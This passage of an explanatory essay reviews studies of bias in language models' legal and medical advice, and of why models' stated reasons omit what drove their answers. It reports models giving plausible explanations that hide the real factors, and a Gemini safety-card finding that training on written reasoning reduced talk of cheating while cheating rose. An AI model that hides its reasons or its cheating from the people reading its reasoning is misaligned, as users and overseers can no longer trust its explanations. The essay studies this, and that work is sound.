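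Some of the other effects are very unlikely to have come from court records. One small model, LFM 7B, gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings, although court judgments don't report the judge's savings. Hu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the effects of sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention.

### Were the more accurate models more biased?

Models whose sentences were closer to those imposed by real courts were also more biased. This is the result that best fits the idea that models inherit bias from historical text. If real sentences contain an unfair gap, a model that reproduces the gap predicts them better than an even-handed model does, as in the example of the imaginary hospital's records.

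But the gaps are too small to explain the differences in accuracy. The models' sentences were off by 65 months on average, with individual models averaging between 46 and 111 months. Adding 10% to a three-year sentence changes it by less than four months, so a model that learned every such gap perfectly could still be off by years.

Noise is a better explanation, because Hu and colleagues measured a model's bias by counting the attributes with a significant effect, and random variation in the answers makes any effect harder to detect. Their temperature test shows this. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the count for Microsoft's Phi 4 fell from 39 to 12, while its average error rose only from 48 to 51 months. Phi 4 had the same parameters at both temperatures, so it still had whatever it had learned from its training text.

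The correlation between average error and the number of biased attributes also depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which made by far the largest errors and had the fewest significant effects. The correlation is −0.70 across all 15 models. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). DeepSeek's R1 32B, the most accurate model, had fewer biased attributes than average.

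Newer and larger models were no less biased than the others. However, most of the 16 models tested were small or medium-sized and didn't reason before answering, and all 16 date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Gay and straight defendants

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) tested whether a defendant's sexual orientation changes the sentence models recommend. Across 3,236 answers from six models, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap was concentrated in cases where orientation was relevant to the story. Adding general legal principles to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

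American law treated gay people harshly until quite recently, so if models had simply inherited that bias, we would expect the opposite result. Post-training that teaches models to take care with minorities is a more likely cause, though the study did not test this. The direction of the effect also differs between studies. In the Chinese cases, at least four models gave gay or bisexual defendants sentences 1% to 5% longer, while DeepSeek's model gave gay defendants sentences about 3% shorter. The two studies used different models, crimes and legal systems, any of which could explain the disagreement.

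### Adam, Eve and the children

The direction of historical bias is easier to predict in family law. Czech law is neutral between parents, but Czech courts have mostly given mothers sole custody, so a model that had learned this pattern would probably favour the mother.

Harašta and colleagues described one divorce in detail to four models and asked what share of the children's time each parent should get. Adam earns more, and Eve took the parental leave. In each version, one parent has one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, hidden debts, violence towards the children, or having moved them to Prague without the other's consent. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

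They never swapped the names, so the parent who took the leave is always Eve. If Adam gets less time than Eve, the reason may therefore be his role in the family rather than his gender. To allow for this, the researchers also ran the case with "Parent1" in place of Adam and "Parent2" in place of Eve. Subtracting the gap between the unnamed parents from the gap between Adam and Eve leaves the effect of the names. The table gives the average percentage of time that each model assigned to the parent with the problem.

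| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of the names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

Three of the four models favoured the mother once she had a woman's name. Llama favoured Eve, but no more than it favoured Parent2.

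Claude's result is suspicious because three of its averages for Eve look like the *other* parent's share. It gave 66.6% of parenting time to an Eve who had repeatedly hurt the children, compared with 8.2% for an Adam who had done so and 2.9% for a Parent2. It also gave 67.9% to an Eve who was violent towards her husband, compared with 30.0% for Parent2, and 60.0% to an Eve who controlled the children's social lives, compared with 38.4% for Parent2. The shares could have been swapped if Claude sometimes listed the parents in a different order when they had names, and the researchers' script then read the wrong number. This would be hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the models' full answers. Excluding these three cases, the effect of the names for Claude falls to about 2 points.

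When the problem was depression or debt, the models mostly proposed a nearly equal split of care, even for Adam. These proposals are closer to recent decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court, which treat shared care as the normal arrangement if certain conditions hold, than to the courts' past practice of giving mothers sole custody. Any bias the models learned from that practice moved their proposals a few points away from the current rule.

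Harašta and colleagues rightly call their evidence exploratory. They used a single family, always mentioned Adam first, and did not test for statistical significance. About 13% of the answers gave no usable ratio. The results also did not favour Eve on every problem. For example, averaged over the four models, Eve got 12.9% of the parenting time when she injected drugs, while Adam got 15.0% when he did.

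### Names, dialect and earlier conversations

In 2024, Stanford researchers tested how a name alone affected GPT-4's advice. Stanford Law School's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* reports that the model suggested offering $150 for a used bicycle when the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 when the name sounded Black. For a car, it suggested $18,000 and $16,000, respectively. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, suggests that the model could have learned this from classified advertisements if Black sellers' cars tend to sell for less there.

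None of the Stanford questions concerned the law, but someone might ask what settlement to accept in the same way. When the Stanford prompt gave a reference price, such as a car's book value, the gap disappeared. Other details sometimes narrowed it and sometimes widened it. Similarly, the racial gap in the eating disorder study appeared only when the symptoms were vague. A settlement question that includes the medical bills and lost wages might be less likely to produce a biased answer than one that only asks what the case is worth, though the Stanford study did not test this.

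Later audits of names have mostly found smaller effects, and some, including Törnberg's, have found effects in the opposite direction. The evidence on dialect has held up better. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues showed models tweets by criminal defendants, and the models chose harsher sentences for those who wrote in African American English. Törnberg's much larger test also found a strong penalty for dialect. But another 2024 study found that dialect made no significant difference to which universities and places to live models recommended.

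Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, criticised this research for putting dialect into prompts in unnatural ways. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people and added a question to the end of each. A legal question might be whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track their phone. Each question was worded the same across conversations, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

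Kearney and colleagues recorded how often answers to legal questions favoured the user over the employer or other opponent. Qwen3 gave favourable answers more often to Black users than to white users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Llama 3 gave them more often to women and non-binary people than to men. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a favourable answer can be wrong. For example, a tenant who is wrongly told that he may stop paying rent could be evicted.

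The results on government benefits are more worrying, because someone who believes they don't qualify may never apply. The prompts stated everything needed to decide whether the user qualified, and the user's gender was irrelevant. Both models were still less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible.

Both models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor to Black, Asian and Hispanic users than to white users with the same symptoms, and less likely to recommend it to older users.

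All these effects were small. For gender and ethnicity they were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would change a 50% chance of a "yes" to at most about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues picked the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, so the effects on ordinary questions should be even smaller.

It is also unclear what the models were responding to. The earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, and many were about the user's values or controversial subjects. Some users may have said who they were. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so differences between Black and white users could partly reflect differences between countries. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could almost never identify Black users from an earlier conversation. If Llama and Qwen are no better at this, they may have been responding to the topics of the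 conversations.

### Memos that favour prosecution

Earlier research traced most of the racial gap in American federal sentences to prosecutors' choice of charges. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) expected to find racial bias in memos that a language model drafted for prosecutors. They took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, gave each suspect a stated race and a matching name, and collected more than 144,000 memos from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each memo came with a score from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 favouring charges.

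The score was 0.45 points higher for white suspects, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the test could have detected a gap of about 1 to 2.5 points, so this is fairly good evidence that race made little difference in these cases. The result applies only to one model from 2023 and to 20 reports.

The model leaned strongly towards prosecution, with an average score above 50 in almost every condition. The researchers also made a second version of each report with a legal flaw in it. Minor and moderate flaws, such as doubtful evidence, lowered the score by only 4 to 6 points when the prompt was detailed and came from a defence lawyer. A severe flaw, such as an unconstitutional search, lowered it by 35 points, to about 39. But when a prosecutor used a short, simple prompt, a case with a severe flaw still scored about 60, so the model recommended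 charges that a court might well throw out.

Pulvino and colleagues stress that the model favoured prosecution even when it was working for the defence. This evidence is limited because the defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and for an ordinary shoplifting arrest the accurate answer may well be that the prosecutor will file charges. The study also has no scores from human prosecutors, so it can't show that the model was harsher than they would have been with the unflawed reports. The results for severe flaws don't depend on that comparison.

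The researchers suspect the bias comes from the training text. Police reports, charging documents and press releases present the prosecution's side, and defence lawyers publish far less. More than 90% of American convictions follow guilty pleas, so few cases leave a full record of the defence. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

Even if they are right, a lopsided record that makes the model worse for every defendant equally isn't historical bias, which requires an unjustified difference between groups. It can still add to a racial gap that begins with police arrests, by removing a check that would have caught some of the unfairness. Suppose officers arrest 100 white people and 100 Black people, and the evidence is too weak to charge 10 of the white people and 20 of the Black people. A careful prosecutor drops those 30 cases. A prosecutor who follows a model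 that always recommends charges pursues all of them, so twice as many Black people as white people are charged without enough evidence. A matched-case audit would find no racial bias in the model, because the model gives every suspect the same answer.

### Law and medicine compared

Kearney and colleagues asked the same two models medical and legal questions after the same conversations, so the two sets of answers can be compared directly. On medical questions, Llama 3 and Qwen3 mostly sent the same groups to the doctor more often (a correlation of 0.68). On legal questions, the two models tended to lean in opposite directions (−0.52). Models that learned a bias from the same body of text should usually agree on whom it favours. The medical results match this expectation, although similar post-training could also produce agreement. The legal results do not match it, and neither do the results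 for women, ethnic minorities and gay defendants in the Chinese cases.

One possible reason is that law varies between countries, and often between states, much more than medicine does. The training text contains many conflicting answers to a question about deposits or custody, so two models could easily learn different ones. The Czech study is the exception. Three of its four models leaned the same way as the courts, but only by a few points if Claude's strangest answers are errors.

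The medical audits have a better standard to compare the models against. Young and Matthews, for instance, could compare the models' opioid choices with an expert's. Hu and colleagues compared the models' sentences with real ones from Chinese courts, but if the judges were biased, a model could match them closely and still be unfair. Legal questions with a definite answer, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, avoid this problem. People are also more likely to ask a chatbot questions like these than to ask it to sentence a criminal.

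## Why the model does not say what its advice rests on

If a model's advice depends on a patient's race or a parent's sex, readers could still catch this as long as the model gave it as a reason. Many audits don't show whether models do so, because the researchers recorded only the advice. Hu and colleagues, for example, told their models to return a sentence without explanation. Studies that compare a model's decisions with its stated reasons often find that the reasons leave out something important. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one may be true:

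- The model has no record of which texts shaped an association, so it can't name them.
- Its explanation is predicted text, like the rest of its answer, and need not describe the computation behind the advice.
- Doctors and judges gave neutral reasons for unequal decisions, and a model that imitates their writing does the same.
- Post-training discourages models from mentioning race or sex but leaves their influence in place.

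### No record of the sources

Each step of training changes billions of parameters slightly, and the model doesn't store which passage led to which change. It can still name the source of some claims, because texts often give the source alongside the claim. For example, papers that print the kidney-function multiplier 1.159 usually mention CKD-EPI nearby. But doctors don't write in discharge notes that Black patients get less morphine. Even if a thousand notes together show this pattern, a model that learned it from them would have no source to name for it.

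A model might still write as if it had a source when it has none. Liu, Zhang and Bala (*Robust or Suggestible?*, 2025) took 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients from an FDA database and asked two models whether the side effect would happen. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex, weight, drug and disease, plus one social detail, such as education, housing or religion. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B justified one answer by writing that "previous studies" had found more abdominal pain in Arabic-speaking patients, but it didn't name any.

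The missing record explains why a model can't trace its advice to old journals, but not why it would leave out the patient's race, which is in the prompt. Models in the drug-safety study sometimes did cite such details. The share of explanations that mentioned the social detail ranged from 0.3% to 53.6%, depending on the model, the detail and the role the model was told to play.

In some of these results, the explanations seem to mention a trait often for one group and rarely for another. In the role of a specialist, GPT-4o predicted the side effect for 58.6% of patients who had not finished high school and 45.6% of those with a postgraduate degree. It mentioned the degree in 47.1% of explanations but the lack of schooling in only 1%. Reluctance to write something unflattering doesn't seem to explain this, because the same model mentioned homelessness in 45.8% of explanations.

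The prompt makes the study hard to interpret. In it, the researchers told the models that the answer was "yes" without the social detail, and then told them to take the detail into account. The paper's accuracy figure therefore measures only how often a model kept predicting harm. The researchers also report no run without a social detail, so the models may have changed some answers for medical reasons, in which case leaving the detail out of the explanation would have been honest.

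### Reasons that fit the answer

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit what decided its answer. When they added hints to prompts, models followed the hints but did not mention them in their explanations. They also wrote ambiguous questions about pairs of people who differed in, for example, race or gender, and added weak evidence about what each person was doing. Models could then use the evidence to justify a choice that followed a stereotype. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work on models that reason before they answer. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hints had changed their answers.

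Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, illustrate the problem with a hiring question. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In both cases its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. After the swap, one explanation treated the older candidate's age as an advantage.

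A model may leave out what its advice rests on because it predicts an explanation the same way it predicts any other text. After a decision to hire a nurse, the likely next words are the reasons a recruiter would give. Training doesn't check those words against the computation that led to the decision. Having the model write its reasoning before the decision doesn't necessarily help, because parameters that favour a female candidate can also make an argument for her more likely.

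Matton and colleagues also measured how well explanations matched decisions on 30 questions from US medical licensing exams. They removed one fact at a time from each case, such as a symptom or a test result, and collected 50 answers to each version. Their measures are

effect of a fact = D(answers without the fact ‖ original answers),

faithfulness = correlation(effects of the facts, how often the explanations cite them),

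where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they change. A faithfulness of 1 means that explanations cite facts in proportion to their effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions these scores are very uncertain (Claude's 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so the order of the three models means little.

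One question concerned a 19-year-old cheerleader with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at practice. Her mental state on arrival, which the case described as alert and oriented, had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and 96% cited her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10.

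Developers have no reason to train a model not to mention that a patient is alert, so post-training probably doesn't explain this omission. The omission suggests that models' explanations leave out important factors of every kind, and could leave out race and sex in the same way. On these questions, the patients' demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the models rarely mentioned them, as we would expect if the explanations were faithful.

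### A feature that responds to Black patients

The studies above compare prompts with answers. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examines what the model computes in between. A model represents each word it processes as a list of a few thousand numbers. Each number helps represent many unrelated ideas, so people can't interpret the list directly.

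A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much smaller network that rewrites this list in terms of features:

list of numbers ≈ W × z + b.

Here z contains the strength of each feature, W contains what each feature adds to the list, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the original list while using few features at once. As a result, only a small number of the roughly 16,000 features in this study are active for any one word, and many of them match something a person would recognise. Researchers infer what a feature means from the passages that activate it most strongly, but the inference can be wrong. The public label for one feature was "vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to replaced heart valves.

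Ahsan and Wallace ran discharge summaries of Black and white patients through two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used ready-made autoencoders to look for the feature that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responds to words such as "African American". When one Black and one white patient are picked at random, this feature responds more strongly to the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance.

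The same feature responded to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The autoencoders learned their features from the models before post-training, but Ahsan and Wallace used the post-trained versions. This fits the earlier evidence that associations survive post-training.

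To test whether the feature affects answers, they strengthened it while the models read 500 short summaries of hospital stays. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and told them to first state the patient's race and to explain their answer. In one example, before the feature was strengthened, the smaller model wrote that the summary didn't mention race and answered "no". With the feature strengthened, it wrote "African American", answered "yes", and explained that the patient was stressed and took medication for a mental health condition.

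Strengthening the feature raised the share of patients whom the model expected to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. Ahsan and Wallace then searched the models' reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none in either model. The smaller model had stated that the patient was Black on the first line of every answer, so it had the information but didn't give it as a reason.

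The 51 and 80 points don't measure how much a patient's race changes ordinary advice. Because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, strengthening it may have directly made the model treat the patient as violent, not only as Black. The experiment does show that these ideas are linked in the model.

### Removing the feature

If one feature causes the bias, removing that feature should reduce it. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple task, in which a model invents a patient with a given condition. They compared removing the feature with telling the model in the prompt to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

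| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removal worked better than the instruction for all three conditions, though 73% is still a lot.

It had far less effect in more realistic tasks than in the belligerence experiment. The researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these three conditions. They also asked both models whether to give pain medication in the Q-Pain cases. They measured bias as the difference in log-odds of a "yes" between the two versions. This gap ranged from −0.20 to 0.51 over the five tests and was statistically significant in all of them. A gap of 0.20 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 55%,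 and a gap of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

This time the researchers removed every race-related feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap didn't change in three of the five tests. It fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for fibroids and from 0.18 to 0.15 for blood pressure in pregnancy. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed four of the five gaps, but in the cocaine test the model overcorrected, answering "yes" more often for white patients.

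Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases the model's representation of race is spread out and mixed with medical concepts. If so, this could also help explain why the model's explanations leave out race. A model can hardly list race as a separate reason if race influences the advice partly through how the model represents "cocaine" or "hypertension".

### The same debt ratio, two decisions

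The largest search for unstated reasons covers neither medicine nor law. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among them. One language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed factors that might affect the decision. Another wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less. A factor counts as an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

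1. Among the applications whose outcome differs between the two versions, significantly more change in one direction than in the other, by McNemar's test.
2. The model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of those changed decisions.

The second condition looks only at changed decisions because those are the ones in which the factor seems to have mattered.

The main example is Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a loan officer. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of its decisions, and it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra loans over 2,500 applications. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read either explanation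 would probably find it sensible.

In the three tasks, all 22 results with an unstated gender effect favoured women, and all 21 with an unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Many of these results test the same preference in different ways, so there are fewer than 43 separate findings. They are good evidence that a model's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed its decision, but given their direction, they don't show that models pass on historical bias without stating it.

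The method seems to work reasonably well. It detected 34 of 40 planted biases when the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors and keep this out of its reasoning. It correctly excluded all 40 when they told the model to state the bias openly.

### Neutral reasons in the record

A model might also leave out race because the people it learned from did. Judges have cited slave cases without mentioning slavery, and the doctors who wrote the discharge summaries in Ahsan and Wallace's study seldom mentioned race. A doctor who undertreats a Black patient's fracture is more likely to write "pain controlled on ibuprofen" than to mention race. The record then contains both the decision and a neutral reason for it, and a model trained to predict the record learns them together.

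No study has isolated this effect, but some earlier results fit it. Medical texts on the kidney formula openly mention race and explain the race term by muscle mass, as GPT-4 did when it recommended a race-based formula in 2023. The literature on pain contains few notes in which a doctor gives race as the reason for prescribing a weaker drug. This comparison is weak, though, because any explanation of a formula with a race term has to mention race.

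Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, would allow a better test. Doctors and judges of that period often gave race as a reason. If models imitate the reasons in their sources, talkie should name race in its explanations more often than its modern twin does. Talkie's post-training was partly modern, though, which could make the result harder to interpret.

Imitation of the sources can't easily explain why current models differ so much. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok wrote, for instance, that an applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by her name. The two models' training text is unlikely to differ enough to explain this gap, so differences in post-training are a more likely cause.

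### Trained not to mention it

The clearest sign of post-training comes from a question that Matton and colleagues gave to three models. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they couldn't tell. The two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous, which is true. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's incomes and left the actions unchanged, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help.

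The ambiguity can't be the whole reason, because the actions were just as ambiguous without the incomes. Mentioning wealth and poverty apparently made the models more cautious, and their explanations left this out. The caution improved their answers, but the same kind of omission would also hide an influence that made answers worse. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not make explanations on this set of questions more faithful, and in some cases made them less so.

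*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports on a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Google found that talk of cheating had fallen by 61%, while signs of cheating had risen by 26%. This case concerned cheating on tasks rather than social bias.

Post-training does not fully explain why models leave these influences out of their explanations. Both Gemma models in the loan test approved formally written applications three to four percentage points more often without citing the tone, even though a loan officer could mention tone without being impolite. The models in the belligerence experiment also readily wrote "African American" when the prompt asked for the patient's race. The evidence best fits the view that models omit many kinds of influence by default, and that post-training makes them more likely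 to omit race and sex. Grok's results suggest that this effect of post-training depends on the developer.

### Is silence concealment?

None of these experiments shows concealment, which would mean that the model could report its real reason but withholds it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many omissions in a model's explanation show only that it is incomplete. A model's computation involves billions of numbers, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave most of it out.

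Researchers gave models hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. In three small models, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. But replacing such a chain of thought with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. In those cases, the written reasoning had helped produce the answer even though it omitted the hint. The two explanations of the debt ratio may be similar. Claude may really have relied on the ratio, while the applicant's religion affected how much weight Claude gave it.

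Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one answer mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint and often just leaves it out. But if each answer mentions the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one mention in k answers is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

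and with p = 0.13 and k = 16 this is already 89%. A patient who reads one answer would still have an 87% chance of not being told. The other two models stayed below 50% even with 16 attempts, and more attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's formatting and not in a person's advice. A patient's race isn't advice either, so models may be less inclined to acknowledge it.

A patient lacks the same information whether the model conceals the basis for its advice or merely omits it, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem.

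Another objection is that these tests use questions a model could answer without writing out its reasoning. Some researchers argue that written reasoning is more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. This is plausible for calculations, since a model that works out a patient's kidney function step by step has to write down the race multiplier if it uses one. But a model can decide whether stomach pain needs emergency care without writing a step in which race would appear. Written reasoning may therefore reveal the most about biased formulas, which a specialist could recognise from the answer anyway.

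The results also depend on how the researchers identified mentions. Ahsan and Wallace searched for particular words, which misses paraphrases. The other studies used language models as judges, and in the study by Matton and colleagues, GPT-4o judged explanations that included its own. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues' judge agreed with two human annotators 84% of the time and mostly erred by counting mentions that the annotators did not, so the study's count of silent biases is, if anything, too low.

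Their 30% threshold has a similar effect. A model that cites religion in 35% of the decisions that religion changed would count as disclosing it, although the other 65% of the explanations would leave it out. They report that most factors were cited either often or hardly at all, so a slightly different threshold would change little. Their definition also counts a denial as a mention. Grok described some applicants' backgrounds as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and that would count as disclosure even if the background had changed the decision.

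## Warnings and remedies, and how well they work

If a model leaves out what its advice is based on, someone has to either warn the reader or fix the advice. Researchers have tested several ways to do each, mostly on a small scale.

### What a useful warning contains

A useful warning gives the reader at least one specific fact about the answer:

- a group attribute, such as race or sex, affected the advice;
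- the rule behind the advice is old, disputed or withdrawn;
- the evidence behind it left out people like the patient.

Suppose a 45-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.8 asks a chatbot whether he can start collecting waiting time for a kidney. The chatbot uses the 2009 formula, calculates his eGFR as 20.9, and tells him to wait until it falls to 20. A general disclaimer that the chatbot isn't a doctor would give him no reason to doubt this number in particular. A useful warning would state that the formula raised his result by 15.9% because he is Black, that the US transplant network has barred such formulas, and that the current one puts him at about 19.1, all of which he could bring up with his clinic.

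Suppose parents in Los Angeles ask a chatbot what their daughter could claim in lost earnings after a brain injury, and it answers $1.54 million. The general disclaimer is that this isn't legal advice. A more useful warning would be that the figure comes from a table of women's earnings, that the men's table gives $2.28 million, and that since 2020 California has barred courts from reducing such damages because of gender. Parents who knew this would be much less likely to settle for $1.6 million.

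The warning also has to be selective. By Bayes' rule,

odds of bias after a warning = odds before × P(warning | biased) ÷ P(warning | unbiased).

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are biased. A disclaimer on every answer leaves the reader's estimate that a given answer is biased at 5%, because it appears on biased and unbiased answers alike. A warning that appears on 80% of biased answers and 10% of the others raises the estimate to about 30% for answers that carry it. About 70% of the answers with a warning would still be unbiased, so the reader also needs to know the reason for the warning.

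### Disclaimers have mostly disappeared

Even general medical disclaimers are now rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 common health questions, three times each. They counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

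The trend is less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, the rate was 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash but 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also tested the models through their programming interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice on a chatbot's page. Advice to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer, although many patients would find it more useful than a reminder that they are talking to an AI.

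The old disclaimers were not well placed either. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, even though the exclusion of women from early trials matters most for drug doses.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting it is a good idea, but a disclaimer in every answer can't help readers tell a biased answer from a fair one. Readers therefore probably lost little protection against historical bias when disclaimers disappeared, though they may have become less cautious in general.

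### Warnings from knowledge and warnings from testing

A model could give some useful warnings itself. The kidney task force's recommendation and the overruling of *Bowers v. Hardwick* are both in published text, so a model can learn them or look them up. A developer could also keep a list of withdrawn formulas and overruled cases and have ordinary software check each answer against it. The software could trigger a warning just by finding a kidney calculation that multiplies by 1.159 or 1.212.

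Medical texts only partly disclose gaps in the evidence. Papers usually report who took part in a study, so a model could tell a woman on chemotherapy that the Cockcroft-Gault equation came from data on 249 men. But textbooks often give the equation or the dose without the study, so the model may have nothing linking it to the people studied.

Some models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients with the same vague symptoms. The models had no record of this difference to report. Finding it required a matched-case audit, so any warning would have to come from a developer or hospital that had seen the results. The warning would apply to a type of case, such as vague signs of an eating disorder, but couldn't establish that race had changed a particular patient's diagnosis.

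A hospital's software could run the audit live by sending each question twice, once with the patient's race changed, and alerting the doctor if the answers differed. With a noise floor of 8.7% and a three-point gap like the one in the stomach-pain example, random variation would cause nearly all the alerts. Repeating the questions helps only with large gaps. If the software ran each version 20 times and the model was close to evenly split, a difference would have to reach about 31 percentage points to stand out from chance, which the 37-point gap in depression diagnoses would do. Detecting a three-point gap reliably would take more than 4,000 runs of each version for each patient.

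### Checking whether a case is still good law

Lawyers already pay for citators, which warn them when a case has been overruled. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit that publishes court opinions, is trying to build a free one with language models. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes the first test. The project mixed 149 overruled Supreme Court decisions with randomly chosen ones that had not been overruled, for a total of about 1,000 records. For each citation, a model read the six sentences before and after it and decided whether the later opinion overruled the earlier one.

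Two numbers matter here. Recall is the share of overruled cases that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90% and an F1 above 80%. Only Mistral Large had precision above 80%, so Claude's precision must have been between 67% and 80%.

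That precision would fall in ordinary use. Suppose a checker finds 90% of overruled cases and wrongly flags 6% of the rest, which is roughly Claude's level. If 150 of 1,000 cases are overruled, it gives 135 correct warnings and 51 false ones. If only 100 of 10,000 are overruled, it gives 90 correct warnings and 594 false ones. A lawyer can check seven or eight warnings to find one real problem, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know how.

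The models in this test are old, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect checker would find only decisions that a court has overruled, so it would miss most slave cases.

### Looking up the current rule

Giving the model current documents should help with outdated claims, but the results have often been disappointing. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experienced lawyers from New Jersey's public defender office asked NotebookLM 100 questions. The tool, which answers from documents the user supplies, had a small set of relevant briefs, but 66% of its answers had problems, including invented citations, wrong references to the sources and missed legal nuances. The paper doesn't report how many answers relied on outdated law.

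The team also considered a search of all state and federal case law but rejected it, partly because it could return decisions that are no longer good law. They cite an earlier estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. They instead built a search of the office's own material, which includes 2,896 briefs and internal documents with alerts about overturned cases. The alerts come from lawyers who have already read the later decisions, but someone has to keep writing them, and briefs up to 25 years old may themselves rely on law that has changed.

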